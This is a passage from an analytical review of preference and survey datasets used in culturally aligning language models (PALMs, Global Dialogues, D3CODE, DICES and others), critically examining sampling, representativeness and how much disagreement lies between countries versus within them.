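In *PALMs* ("Population Aligned Language Models"), Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used the dataset to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. The number of training pairs ranged from 92,348 for France to 192,696 for India.

Their main idea was to add reasons to the preferences. They gave Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, an annotator's demographic profile, the prompt, a response and the annotator's verdict on it. Qwen then wrote explanations of the verdict based on five psychological theories of personality, national culture, personal values, moral intuitions and beliefs about the world. The team trained each country's model on the preferred responses, then used DPO with the explanations placed before the responses as context. The training did not reward the model for reproducing the explanations.

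To test the models, the team gave them demographic profiles from each country and compared their answers with human data on personality, cultural norms, opinions and morality. The opinion questions came from Pew and the morality questions from the World Values Survey. The table shows the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Country | Untrained Llama | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trained without explanations | Full PALMs method |
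|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.522 | 0.642 | 0.683 | 0.726 |
| India | 0.490 | 0.646 | 0.653 | 0.738 |
| Brazil | 0.468 | 0.592 | 0.588 | 0.618 |
| France | 0.491 | 0.634 | 0.613 | 0.647 |
| Italy | 0.487 | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.703 |

The annotators' preferences alone raised Llama's score by 0.10 to 0.16, a better result than Agarwal and colleagues got when they trained on the same dataset as a comparison for PLURAL. Agarwal's team used only conversations that annotators had started, which left 53,988 examples for India and 32,648 for Brazil, and tested against GLOBE's scores for managers. Dey and colleagues used more of the data and also told the model about the person it was meant to represent. The two results are therefore compatible, and they show how much a dataset's apparent value depends on the test.

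The full method beat Gemini by a relative 8.6% on average, although the small leads in Brazil and France could be due to chance. Without the explanations, the trained models did slightly worse than Gemini in Brazil and clearly worse in Italy. So a good part of the advantage comes from text that Qwen wrote about the annotators rather than from what the annotators chose.

These explanations are guesses, and Dey and colleagues describe them as plausible accounts rather than facts about what anyone was thinking. Two reviewers rated a sample of them on how well they applied each theory to the profile, but an explanation that was only a fluent stereotype could also score well on that. The annotators had written their own reasons for many of these choices. Training on those reasons instead would show whether the invented explanations add anything beyond what people said themselves.

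None of the baselines was trained on a different country's annotators, so, as with PLURAL, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is specific to a country. The team also translated all the training data into English to keep language from affecting the comparison, but this gave up one of the dataset's main strengths.

Dey and colleagues report that their models also predicted preferences in PRISM well, with 64.2% accuracy for India compared with Gemini's 59.3%. But PRISM had so few Indian participants that this is very weak evidence about Indian preferences.

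The Community Alignment paper acknowledges that treating a country as one population hides regional, linguistic and economic differences. The annotator profiles reduce this problem somewhat, but they include only what annotators were asked. A Dalit woman and a Brahmin woman of the same age, education and politics, both from Hindi-speaking families, would have identical profiles, so the Indian model could not distinguish them.

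## Global Dialogues: repeated polls of about a thousand people worldwide

Global Dialogues is a series of polls by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that wants the public to have more say in how AI develops. Each round surveys about a thousand people across 50 to 70 countries, whereas Community Alignment recruited thousands of people in five. Participants answer questions about AI rather than compare model responses. The questions include whether they trust AI, what they use it for and who should benefit from it.

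The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. *Built on Shared Knowledge*, from the same organization, reports the results of an eighth round, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries answered questions about how to share the wealth that AI might create.

### How a round works

The project's staff write the questions and repeat some of them in every round to track change. AI companies, governments and civil society groups can also propose questions, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's announcement of the series, *Global Dialogues*. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study that Prolific published about its own client, describes the rest of the process. Software and human editors translate the questions into seven languages. Prolific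 recruits the participants, who spend about 30 minutes on Remesh, the platform that Zhang and colleagues used to choose the values for their survey.

Some questions are multiple choice. In round eight, people chose between a society that guarantees everyone a job and one that guarantees everyone an income, and 52% chose the job and 39% the income. Participants also explained their choice in their own words and voted on other people's explanations, which Remesh translates as they come in. One person wrote that working was part of their purpose in life, and that answer got 60% agreement.

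Remesh ranks the written answers by how many participants agree with them. Nobody can vote on hundreds of answers in half an hour, and Banks mentions a "predictive algorithm", so the agreement figures presumably combine real votes with estimates of how people would have voted. The estimates may be least accurate for people with unusual views, because fewer other participants vote like them.

Ranking by overall agreement also favours the majority. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) tested a process that instead used bridging-based ranking, which favours answers that appeal to groups who usually disagree. Suppose 900 participants belong to a majority and 100 to a minority. Answer A is supported by 90% of the majority and 20% of the minority, and answer B by 70% and 65%. A leads on overall agreement, with 83% to B's 69.5%.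 Ranking by support in the least supportive group would put B first, with 65% to A's 20%.

### Who takes part

Prolific sorts countries into regions and gives each region a share of the places equal to its share of the world's population. In Banks's example, Southeast Asia would get 8.5% of the places, or about 88 out of 1,041. In regions where Prolific has many members, it also sets targets by sex and country. In regions where it has few, people from any country in the region can take part, first come, first served. If most of a region's members live in one country, they could therefore fill most of its places. When the PRISM team recruited in 2023, every eligible African worker on Prolific lived in South Africa. Prolific has since added countries for Global Dialogues.

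The index describes the project as surveying "a representative sample of the globe", and the Collective Intelligence Project told a reader that the sample was stratified and representative. In its notes on round eight, the project writes more cautiously that the survey is not a nationally representative poll and that participants are mostly young (67% are under 35), urban and comfortable with technology. Both descriptions could be true, since a sample might match the world as a whole without matching any one country. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) is sceptical that surveys can capture diverse perspectives, and lists the project's earlier work among those that assume they can.

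### How closely the sample matches the world

The best evidence comes from within the project. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, audited the first seven rounds, which he describes as "online purposive sampling", meaning that the organisers picked people for their traits rather than at random. His score compares each group's share of the sample, $p_i$, with its share of the world's population, $q_i$:

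$$\text{GRI} = 1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0.7 means that 30% of the sample would have to move to other groups to match the population.

| Traits | Average score over seven rounds | Best achievable with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | |
| Continent | 0.83 | |
| Religion | 0.81 | |
| Country | 0.60 | |
| Country and religion | 0.50 | 0.94 |
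| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.79 |

A thousand people cannot fill thousands of small groups in exact proportion, and the last column adjusts for this. Even with that adjustment, the sample reached only about 43% of the best possible score on country, gender and age.

The continent score shows that Prolific did not fill all its regional quotas, because a sample that met them would score close to 1. Banks mentions that staff redistribute unfilled places, which may explain why about 17% of the sample ended up on the wrong continents.

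When participants were compared with the world's population only by whether they lived in urban or rural areas, the score was about 0.63 in every round. With only two groups, that means each group's share of participants differed from its share of the world's population by about 37 percentage points. About 45% of the world's population lived in rural areas in 2018, the year of the figures Hadfield used, so only around 8% of participants can have been rural.

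Weighting could correct some of these gaps, but the project's summaries give plain percentages and do not mention it. Weighting would also make the results less precise. Hadfield measures this cost with the design effect, the factor by which weighting shrinks a sample's useful size:

$$\text{deff}=\sum_i \frac{q_i^2}{p_i}$$

A group with 10% of the world's people but 2% of the sample adds 0.5 to this sum, whereas a proportionally sampled group of the same size would add 0.1. The sum averaged 3.04 for country, gender and age, which would reduce a typical round of 1,075 people to the equivalent of about 350. Hadfield's figure is 189 because he also discounts participants who don't match a group in the population data. His numbers imply that about half of the participants didn't match, which is surprisingly many, and the paper does not explain why. For country and urban or rural home, a typical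 round was equivalent to about 96 people. Weighting also cannot make up for groups with no participants.

Global Dialogues scores higher than the World Values Survey, which averages only 0.20 on country, gender and age, because the score rewards covering many countries and a typical World Values Survey wave covers fewer. But after the same adjustments, an average wave is equivalent to about 5,700 people. The survey also selects people by probability sampling, while Prolific's participants signed up for a website. Hadfield acknowledges that his score cannot detect bias in how people enter each group. A 60-year-old villager who does paid studies online counts the same as one who has never used a computer, though their opinions of AI probably differ a lot.

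### What 1,041 people can show about 64 countries

In a simple random sample of $n$ people, an evenly split question has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}$$

The margin of error for all 1,041 people in round eight is about 3 percentage points. But they came from 64 countries, an average of 16 people per country, and the margin for 16 people is about 24 points. If half of the 16 agreed with a statement, national support could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 74%. Two countries with 16 people each would have to differ by about 35 points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. These are best cases, since they assume that everyone in a country was equally likely to take part.

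A margin of error of 5 percentage points in every country would require about 385 people in each, or nearly 25,000 in total. Pooling the first seven rounds gives an average of about 125 people per country and a margin of about 9 points, but only for questions that the project asked in every round.

The project says that it wanted an overview of regional patterns rather than precise estimates for each country. Regions are easier to estimate than countries, but many of the differences between them are still too small to trust. In round eight, the reason participants most often gave for sharing AI's benefits was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. The project reports that Europe reversed the order, with 41% citing job losses and 39% shared knowledge. Even if the sample had 200 Europeans, about twice their share of the world's population, chance could easily produce a two-point gap.

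Larger gaps are more informative. Only 10% of Buddhist participants agreed with one answer, that a guaranteed income would lead to dullness and violence, compared with 74% of participants in Western Asia. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a 64-point gap unless the groups were tiny. But the project picked the most divisive answers from many answers and groups, and such a search tends to exaggerate the widest gaps.

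### What online recruitment does to the findings

According to the index, 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly, 43% weekly and 15% daily. The participants were all online, mostly young and used to digital work. In round eight, 98% of them encountered AI at least weekly. The worldwide figure is almost certainly lower, because people who have never used a chatbot cannot use one for emotional support.

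How much lower depends on the people the poll missed. If a share $s$ of the world's adults resemble the participants, and a share $r$ of everyone else uses AI for emotional support monthly, the true figure is

$$0.67s+r(1-s)$$

If half of all adults resemble the participants and 10% of the others seek such support, the overall share is about 39%. If 80% resemble them and 30% of the others seek it, the share is about 60%. Polling more people on Prolific would not show which figure is more accurate, because the two differ only in the assumptions used for people outside its pool.

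Agnew, the project's research director, nonetheless writes that more than one in ten people "across the planet" use AI for emotional support daily. If 15% of people like the participants do so and nobody else does, this is true only if at least two thirds of humanity, including children, resemble the participants. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls AI companionship "still niche" and cites experts who expect 10% of American adults to use an AI companion daily by 2027. Emotional support is broader than companionship, so the two reports do not directly conflict, but the difference is a reason for caution.

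Stanford HAI also describes how online sampling can affect comparisons between countries. In an online survey of employees in 47 countries, over 80% of those in Nigeria and India said they regularly used AI at work, far more than in most rich countries. The Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. Data on whole populations showed the opposite pattern, with more AI use in richer countries. The researchers who ran the survey reply that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. Those controls would not correct for other ways in which people who answer online surveys are unusual.

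The same problem could explain why 80% of round eight's participants in sub-Saharan Africa expected AI's benefits to reach their region. People who earn money on an international website have already benefited from digital technology more than most of their neighbours. The result may also reflect, as the project suggests, experience of technologies that let poorer countries skip older infrastructure.

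Some headlines have problems unrelated to sampling. The index states that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Banks gives what look like the original figures: 58% trusted their chatbots and 30% trusted their representatives. Based on those figures alone, the share who trusted chatbots but not representatives could be anywhere from 28% to 58%. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. That claim is based on the 36.3% who had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, and someone could easily feel understood by a chatbot without thinking it conscious.

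Repeated polling helps with some of this, because if every round is skewed in the same way, a change between rounds can be real even though each round's estimate is wrong. But the sample's match to the world on age improved from 0.66 in the first round to 0.74 in the seventh, so some apparent changes in opinion may come from a change in who took part. If each round, after weighting, is equivalent to a random sample of about 350 people, a change also has to exceed about 7 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

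### Three other ways to ask people worldwide

The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* covers fewer countries in more depth. The polling company Gallup is asking about AI in its 2026 World Poll, and Lau and Nugroho describe how the questions were written in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on interviews with the company's own users.

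| | Reach | How people take part | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, round eight | 1,041 people, 64 countries | Online, through Prolific | People who are offline or not on Prolific |
| UNDP | 21,214 people, 21 countries | By phone in 19 countries, online in Germany and the US | People in other countries, and people without a phone in those 19 |
| Gallup | More than 140 countries | By phone or in person | Children under 15 and people in countries it does not cover |
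| Anthropic | 80,508 people, 159 countries | In a chat with Claude, Anthropic's AI model | People without a personal Claude account |

UNDP surveyed about 1,000 people in each country between November 2024 and January 2025, so its national estimates would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points under simple random sampling. It ran the survey in 36 languages, which let it reach people whom Global Dialogues excludes by using only seven. The agency describes the samples as nationally representative, with quotas for age, gender and education. It used random-digit dialling only "in some cases". In this method, a computer generates phone numbers so that people with unlisted numbers can be reached.

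UNDP says the survey represents 63% of the world's population, which is the combined share of the 21 countries surveyed. This figure doesn't measure how well the respondents match the populations of those countries. China and Comoros, an island country with under a million people, each supplied about 1,000 respondents. A plain average would give each Comorian over a thousand times the influence of each Chinese person. Weighting countries by population would fix that, but then about 2,000 respondents in China and India would carry more than half the weight.

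Gallup's design comes closest to sampling the whole population. Gallup generally uses random-digit dialling or national lists of phone numbers, or sends interviewers to randomly selected households, where a computer picks the person to interview. It then weights each sample to match the country's population aged over 15.

Survey questions about AI need to make sense to people who don't use it. Lau and Nugroho describe 48 interviews that tested Gallup's questions in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. An abstract definition of AI confused people, so the final version mentions uses such as writing text and names tools familiar in each country. Many people also rejected a choice between feeling hopeful and worried, and one Indian participant called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup now asks about each emotion separately.

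People who have heard of AI but never used it answer the attitude questions, while those who have never heard of it skip them. For example, if 60% of people in a country have heard of AI and half of those feel hopeful, only 30% of the population has reported feeling hopeful. An online panel would probably miss most of the other 40% and could report 50% as the national figure.

Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude conducted the interviews in 70 languages, and Claude also sorted the answers into categories. The 80,508 participants already used Claude and chose to be interviewed, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about a third of a percentage point, doesn't measure how far their answers might be from world opinion. According to Anthropic, the interviewer was available only on personal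 accounts, which left out people who use Claude solely through an employer's account.

The regional numbers reflect Claude's user base. About 23,000 participants were in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe. Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania had about 2,000 each, although sub-Saharan Africa has over 25 times as many people as Oceania. Two thirds of participants viewed AI positively overall, and positive views were more common in poorer countries. Anthropic suggests that its users there may be unusually enthusiastic early adopters. The interviews also covered hopes before concerns.

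Only 16% of these active users mentioned emotional support as a benefit of AI. The gap between this figure and the 67% in Global Dialogues is at least partly due to different methods. Global Dialogues measured how often people use AI for emotional support, while Anthropic counted people who brought it up in a broader conversation, so the two figures aren't interchangeable.

The interviews are more useful for finding needs that a questionnaire might miss. One Ukrainian participant who cannot speak had built a text-to-speech program with Claude to talk with friends, and an American living in a homeless shelter used AI to plan a business. A representative sample of 1,000 might include nobody in either situation. But the study cannot show how common such experiences are, and Anthropic didn't ask directly about many personal traits. *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026),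 Anthropic's follow-up, warns that some of the occupations and career stages it reports could be wrong because Claude inferred them from what people happened to mention.

### Consultation and use

Banks writes that AI labs use Global Dialogues data to test whether their models fit public values, but names no lab or model. The clearest documented use is the project's own plan, described by Agnew, to treat participants' answers as "ground truth" for testing whether language models can predict the views of particular groups. The small samples also limit this use. If 16 people represent a country and 30% of them agree with a statement, a model that predicts 50% may be closer to national opinion than the poll is.

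Anyone can download the data, and other researchers have built on it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge* attracted more than 500 participants from 30 countries, who made benchmarks, games, films and research papers. One winner mapped attitudes in over 40 countries and concluded that people in developed countries focus on ethics, while those in developing countries focus on economic concerns. Comparing groups of countries is more reliable than comparing individual countries, since each group contains many more respondents.

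OpenAI hosted an event for the challenge, where one of its researchers moderated and another judged. This shows that people at the company heard about the work, but not that it changed a model. The project also names OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute as organisations that committed to taking public views into account. They made that commitment as part of an earlier series of consultations in 2023 and 2024. When Global Dialogues launched, the project was still inviting organisations to make the same commitment to it.

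The other surveys have clearer audiences. UNDP used its results in its flagship publication, the 2025 *Human Development Report*, which informs governments but does not bind them. Anthropic says that its interviews "help shape how we build Claude", and they led it to plan a further study of how Claude affects users' wellbeing over time. However, it does not identify any change to Claude's behaviour that resulted from what people said.

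## D3CODE and DICES: how far country and social group explain disagreement

People may disagree about a chatbot's response because of their country, their social group, their temperament or a moment's inattention. Most of the projects described so far cannot separate these causes well. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and Global Dialogues has about 16 people per country. D3CODE and DICES, two datasets from teams led by Google researchers, are better suited to this because many people judged the same text. In D3CODE, people in 21 countries rated how offensive online comments were. In DICES, 60 or more people judged whether each chatbot response was safe. The results date from 2023 and 2024. Both datasets concern harm, so they do not show how much people differ in what they want from a chatbot.

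### D3CODE: the same comments in eight regions

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) report ratings from 4,309 people recruited through an online survey pool. They aimed for at least 500 people per region and 100 per country, and fell short of 100 only in South Korea and Qatar. Within each region, they limited men and women to 60% each and aimed for at least 15% of participants to be 50 or older, but they missed the age target in Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. All participants had to report a high level of English.

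| Region | Countries | People | Aged 50 or over | Agreement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Ghana, Nigeria | 530 | 10% | 1.36 |
| North America | Canada, US | 551 | 21% | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | Germany, Netherlands, UK | 552 | 22% | 1.22 |
| Arab culture | Egypt, Qatar, UAE | 516 | 15% | 1.17 |
| Latin America | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | 549 | 13% | 1.15 |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | 517 | 26% | 1.15 |
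| Indian cultural sphere | India, Singapore | 554 | 21% | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | China, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam | 540 | 19% | 1.00 |

The 4,554 comments came from two public collections of English social media posts. Half were comments that earlier raters had tended to disagree about, 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% used moral language. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people from every region rated each comment.

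The researchers included five items they considered harmless among the 40 as tests, and excluded anyone who marked one as offensive. One test read "Don't be so hard on yourself. Your life will go on." Someone could sincerely find that dismissive, so the check may have removed a little real disagreement along with the careless raters.

Participants could also say that they did not understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. A language barrier would produce the opposite pattern if everyone admitted when they did not understand. Perhaps people who had qualified for the study by claiming good English were reluctant to admit this. If so, some of their ratings reflect misunderstandings that the analysis counts as cultural differences.

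The agreement ratio in the table divides the agreement among people in a region by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that people in the region agree more with each other than with outsiders. For three regions (sub-Saharan Africa, North America and Western Europe), the ratio remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. But agreement within every region was low, between 0.09 and 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, partly because the researchers had picked comments that divide people.

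Davani and colleagues also report that the regions split most over comments mentioning social groups. They measured this with the standard deviation of the eight regions' majority votes, which averaged 0.47 for these comments, 0.41 for the disputed comments and 0.31 for those with moral language. If each region's vote was a simple yes or no, random votes would give an average of about 0.46. A region's vote on one comment could rest on three people, so the measure cannot distinguish regions that differ from one another from regions that are each evenly split. Individual examples have the same limitation, including a comment about transgender athletes that four of the eight regions called offensive.

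### How much of the disagreement is between countries

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a companion study on the same data, compared average ratings across regions. Participants from the Arab countries gave the highest ratings (1.19, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 4), and those from Oceania and the Sinosphere gave the lowest (0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the differences remained after controlling for age, gender or social status. Giving half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the differences somewhat.

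With over 4,000 participants, even small differences are statistically significant. To see how large they are, researchers split the variance, a measure of how spread out the answers are, into a part between countries and a part within them:

$$\text{between-country share}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose three hypothetical countries of equal size have average scores of 4, 5 and 6 on some value. The variance between them is $(1+0+1)/3=0.67$. If people in each country have a standard deviation of 2, the variance within countries is 4. Differences between countries then account for $0.67/4.67$, or about 14%, of the total variance.

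In the D3CODE ratings, countries accounted for 2.9% of the variance and regions for another 0.7%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%. The remaining 57% came from differences between the comments and from variation the model could not explain. Surveys of values usually compare people rather than comments, so a comparison with them is fairer without that 57%. Country and region then account for 3.6 of the remaining 43.1 percentage points, or about 8% of the differences between people.

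This figure may be too low for the general population. People who speak fluent English and take paid surveys online are probably more alike across countries than other people are. The comments were also in English, and Davani and colleagues acknowledge that such comments contain fewer of the insults and political references that matter in particular places. People in India and Brazil might disagree much more about comments on caste, for example.

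The sample from China also had a large effect on the results. Participants there rated comments as far less offensive than participants in any other country, with an average below 0.6. More than two thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, and the researchers could not tell whether the low ratings reflected Chinese norms or this particular group of raters. The differences between regions remained without China, but a result about cultural distance changed. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) had measured each country's cultural distance from the United States with a statistic adapted from population genetics, which compares the variation between two populations with the total variation. People in countries closer to the United States tended to find the comments less offensive. With 21 countries, one unusual sample can change whether such a trend is statistically significant, and this one was significant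 only when the researchers left China out.

### What moral values add

After rating the comments, participants completed a 36-statement morality questionnaire, which scored them from 1 to 5 on care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match a person's contribution), authority, loyalty and purity. The researchers sorted participants into six clusters with similar scores and calculated the same agreement ratio as for regions. The ratio ranged from 0.75 to 1.46 and was significantly above 1 in only one cluster. People with similar moral scores therefore generally did not judge comments more alike than people from the same region did.

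The companion study calls individual moral values "crucial". As evidence, it reports that regions differ in care and purity, and that people who score higher on these values rate comments as more offensive. Together, these two links account for a small part of the regional differences. The effects passing through care and purity were 0.034 and 0.007 in size, while the highest and lowest regional averages were 0.39 apart.

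Care also explains little of the difference between individuals. Someone who scored a full point above their country's average on care rated comments only 0.14 points higher. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3, which is a variance of about 1.75, and differences between individuals made up 39.5% of that variance, or 0.69. Even if care scores had a standard deviation of one point, which is a lot on a five-point scale where most people score high, care would contribute only $0.14^2=0.02$, or about 3% of the variance between individuals.

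Most of the 39.5% therefore has some other source. Part of it may be that some people tend to give higher ratings on any scale. Davani and colleagues also conclude that a person's own care score matters more than the national average, because the national effect was not statistically significant. But the estimated national effect was larger (0.27 against 0.14), and it was less certain because it was based on 21 countries rather than thousands of people.

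### DICES: a hundred raters for one conversation

D3CODE has many countries but few ratings per comment from each, while DICES has fewer countries but more ratings per conversation from each. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked raters to judge a chatbot's last response in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
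|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 93 in India and 80 in the US | 123 in the US |
| Raters who failed quality checks | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 104, after the checks |
| Main traits balanced | Country and gender | Race or ethnicity, age and gender |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

For the American set, the team aimed for ten people in each combination of three age groups and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Latino and white). The final 104 raters included 21 to 25 people from each of these racial groups and 13 multiracial people. Almost half of the raters were in the youngest age group.

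One conversation shows why this many ratings are useful. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that the tree would be there when they got back. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the gap.

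Most datasets use three to five raters per item and keep the majority label. A majority of three raters drawn at random from the white group would label this response unsafe about 30% of the time, compared with about 78% for three raters from the Black group. The researchers chose this example because it is striking, so it does not show how often such gaps occur, but a dataset with three ratings per item could not have revealed this gap.

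Trust and safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations. On 34% of them, the majority of raters disagreed with the experts, and in nearly all of these cases the experts considered the conversation unsafe while the majority considered it safe.

The way DICES combines answers may exaggerate the importance of individual habits. It counts a rater as calling a response unsafe if they answered "yes" to any safety question. Suppose a rater has a 3% chance of answering "yes" to each question by mistake, independently of the others. They would then call a harmless response unsafe 39% of the time with 16 questions and 52% of the time with 24. Careful and careless raters could therefore appear to have different standards of safety.

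### What appears only when traits are combined

Researchers call it intersectionality when a combination of traits, such as being Black and a woman, has effects that neither trait has alone. Homan and colleagues looked for this by pooling both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and over 100,000 judgments. In simplified form, their model gives rater $i$ and conversation $j$ a score for how likely an "unsafe" verdict is:

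$$z_{ij}=a_i+c_j+\beta_{\text{race}}+\beta_{\text{gender}}+\beta_{\text{race}\times\text{gender}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the rater's general strictness and $c_j$ is how bad the conversation is. The full model also includes age, education and the phase of data collection. If the last term is zero, the gap between women and men is the same in every racial group.

The clearest combined effect of race and gender was among East Asian women. White women were somewhat more likely than white men to call a response unsafe, but East Asian women were less likely than East Asian men to do so. The paper expresses combined effects as ratios, where 1 means no effect beyond the separate effects of race and gender. The ratio for East Asian women was 0.47 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.93). The paper also presents South Asian women as unusually likely to call responses unsafe, but their ratio was 1.56 (0.87 to 2.83), so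 there may be no combined effect for them. Because the model tested seven combinations of race and gender, one interval that narrowly excludes 1 is only suggestive evidence.

Homan and colleagues go further and state that racial differences emerge only in combination with other traits. Their simpler model, which leaves out these combinations, contradicts this. There, South Asian and Indigenous raters were clearly more likely than white raters to call a response unsafe, and East Asian raters clearly less likely. These differences seem to vanish in the larger model because its figure for each race describes only a reference group within that race, such as men in the first phase.

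The South Asian result may also partly reflect differences between raters in India and the United States, rather than race. The model has no term for country, although the first two phases recruited raters in both. At least 25 of the 46 South Asian raters must have come from those phases, because the later American phase had only 21 Asian raters in total, and many of them were probably in India.

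The results for Indigenous raters are even less certain. Their estimated chance of calling a response unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for the most harmful ones, a much steeper rise than among white raters. But there were only ten Indigenous raters, and the category combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and Indigenous Mexicans. An apparent effect of education in this group would have been based on even fewer people, and its interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71.

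Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the model predicted ratings about as well without combinations as with them. Combinations may still matter for particular groups, but they explained little of the overall disagreement in this data.

*SimBench* (2025) reuses the DICES-990 ratings to test whether language models can predict how groups of people answer, with 27,748 questions and an average of 72 human responses to each. It groups the raters by country, age, gender and education, but not race. Because it uses the same human answers, it does not test whether Homan and colleagues' findings would hold for new raters.

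### The same split in research on values

Psychologists and management researchers have long argued about how much of the variation in values is between countries. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) challenge treating "country" and "culture" as interchangeable. They combined 558 studies of work-related values from 32 countries. Over 80% of the variation was within countries, according to a summary in Cultural Detective's *Biggest Culture Gaps Within Not Between Countries*.

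*Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), a critique of national culture scores, collects several lower figures. One comes from Geert Hofstede, whose research on IBM employees made such scores popular. He found that nationality explained only 4.2% of the variance between individuals.

The last column of the table below illustrates each share with two equally large countries that have the same spread of opinion. It gives the percentage of people in each country who fall above the midpoint between the two countries' averages. If those averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, the between-country share is $d^2/(d^2+4)$.

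| Source | What it measured | Between-country share | People above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyserman and colleagues (2002) | Individualism and collectivism | 1.2% | 54% and 46% |
| Gerhart and Fang (2005) | Hofstede's data, recalculated | 2% to 4% | Up to 58% and 42% |
| Hofstede | Work-related values | 4.2% | 58% and 42% |
| Davani and colleagues | Offensiveness, differences between people only | About 8% | 62% and 38% |
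| Taras and colleagues | Four work-related values | Just under 20% | 69% and 31% |

These figures depend on the countries, the questions and how precisely the researchers measured each person, so they are not measurements of one underlying quantity. In the example with three countries, suppose that a hasty questionnaire adds random error with a variance of 4 to everyone's score. The national averages stay the same, but the between-country share falls from 14% to 8%, because random error in individual answers always counts as variation within countries.

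Fischer and Schwartz (*Whence differences in value priorities?*, 2011) checked whether the pattern depends on the questionnaire. They used three measures of values, with about 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,000 people in representative European samples, and 85,000 people in the World Values Survey. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. This fits the survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which five countries looked very similar on everyday requests.

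### Why a small share can still matter

Even a large difference between countries can leave most of the variance within them. In the earlier example, 83% of Russians and 41% of Americans chose a strong economy over a good democracy. If the two countries count equally, only about 19% of the variance in answers is between them, yet few people would conclude that nationality is irrelevant to this question.

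Developers often reduce many answers to a single decision, which can make small differences decisive. At Hofstede's 4.2%, 58% of people in one country and 42% in the other could favour a response. A majority vote would approve it in the first country and reject it in the second, although most of the disagreement is within each country. A developer who recruited in only one of them would train the model only on that country's majority answer.

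A low average share can also hide a few questions on which countries differ greatly, and those may matter more to users than the many on which they agree. Even a small difference can affect many people when one system serves them all. Davani and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with those of Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores comments for toxicity. Its scores matched majority opinion best in Latin America and the Arab countries, and worst in Oceania and the Sinosphere. A perfect match was unlikely because the tool measures toxicity rather than offensiveness. Still, a website that uses it to remove comments would fit some regions' standards better than others'.

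The between-country share of variation is better evidence for deciding how to spend a fixed recruitment budget. If most of the variation is within countries, a handful of people from each of 60 countries will miss most of it. PRISM's regional rankings are hard to trust for the same reason.

### Differences within a country need not follow group lines

Variation within a country includes differences of age, politics, personality and mood, and people within any minority also disagree with each other. The "80% within countries" figure therefore cannot show that national averages mainly hide marginalized groups. In D3CODE, the 39.5% of variance between individuals would be just as large if every religious and ethnic group in a country had the same average.

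The opposite mistake is to conclude that a group does not matter because it explains little variance. Suppose a minority makes up a share $p$ of a country, and its average is $d$ standard deviations from the majority's. If opinions are equally spread within both groups, the gap between them accounts for this share of the country's variance:

$$\frac{p(1-p)d^2}{1+p(1-p)d^2}$$

If two groups differ by one standard deviation, which is a large gap, group membership would explain 20% of the variance when the groups are equal in size, 8% when the minority is 10% of the total, and 2% when it is 2% of the total. The share falls only because the minority is smaller, so the variance explained by ethnicity or religion is a poor guide to how badly a system fits a small group's views.

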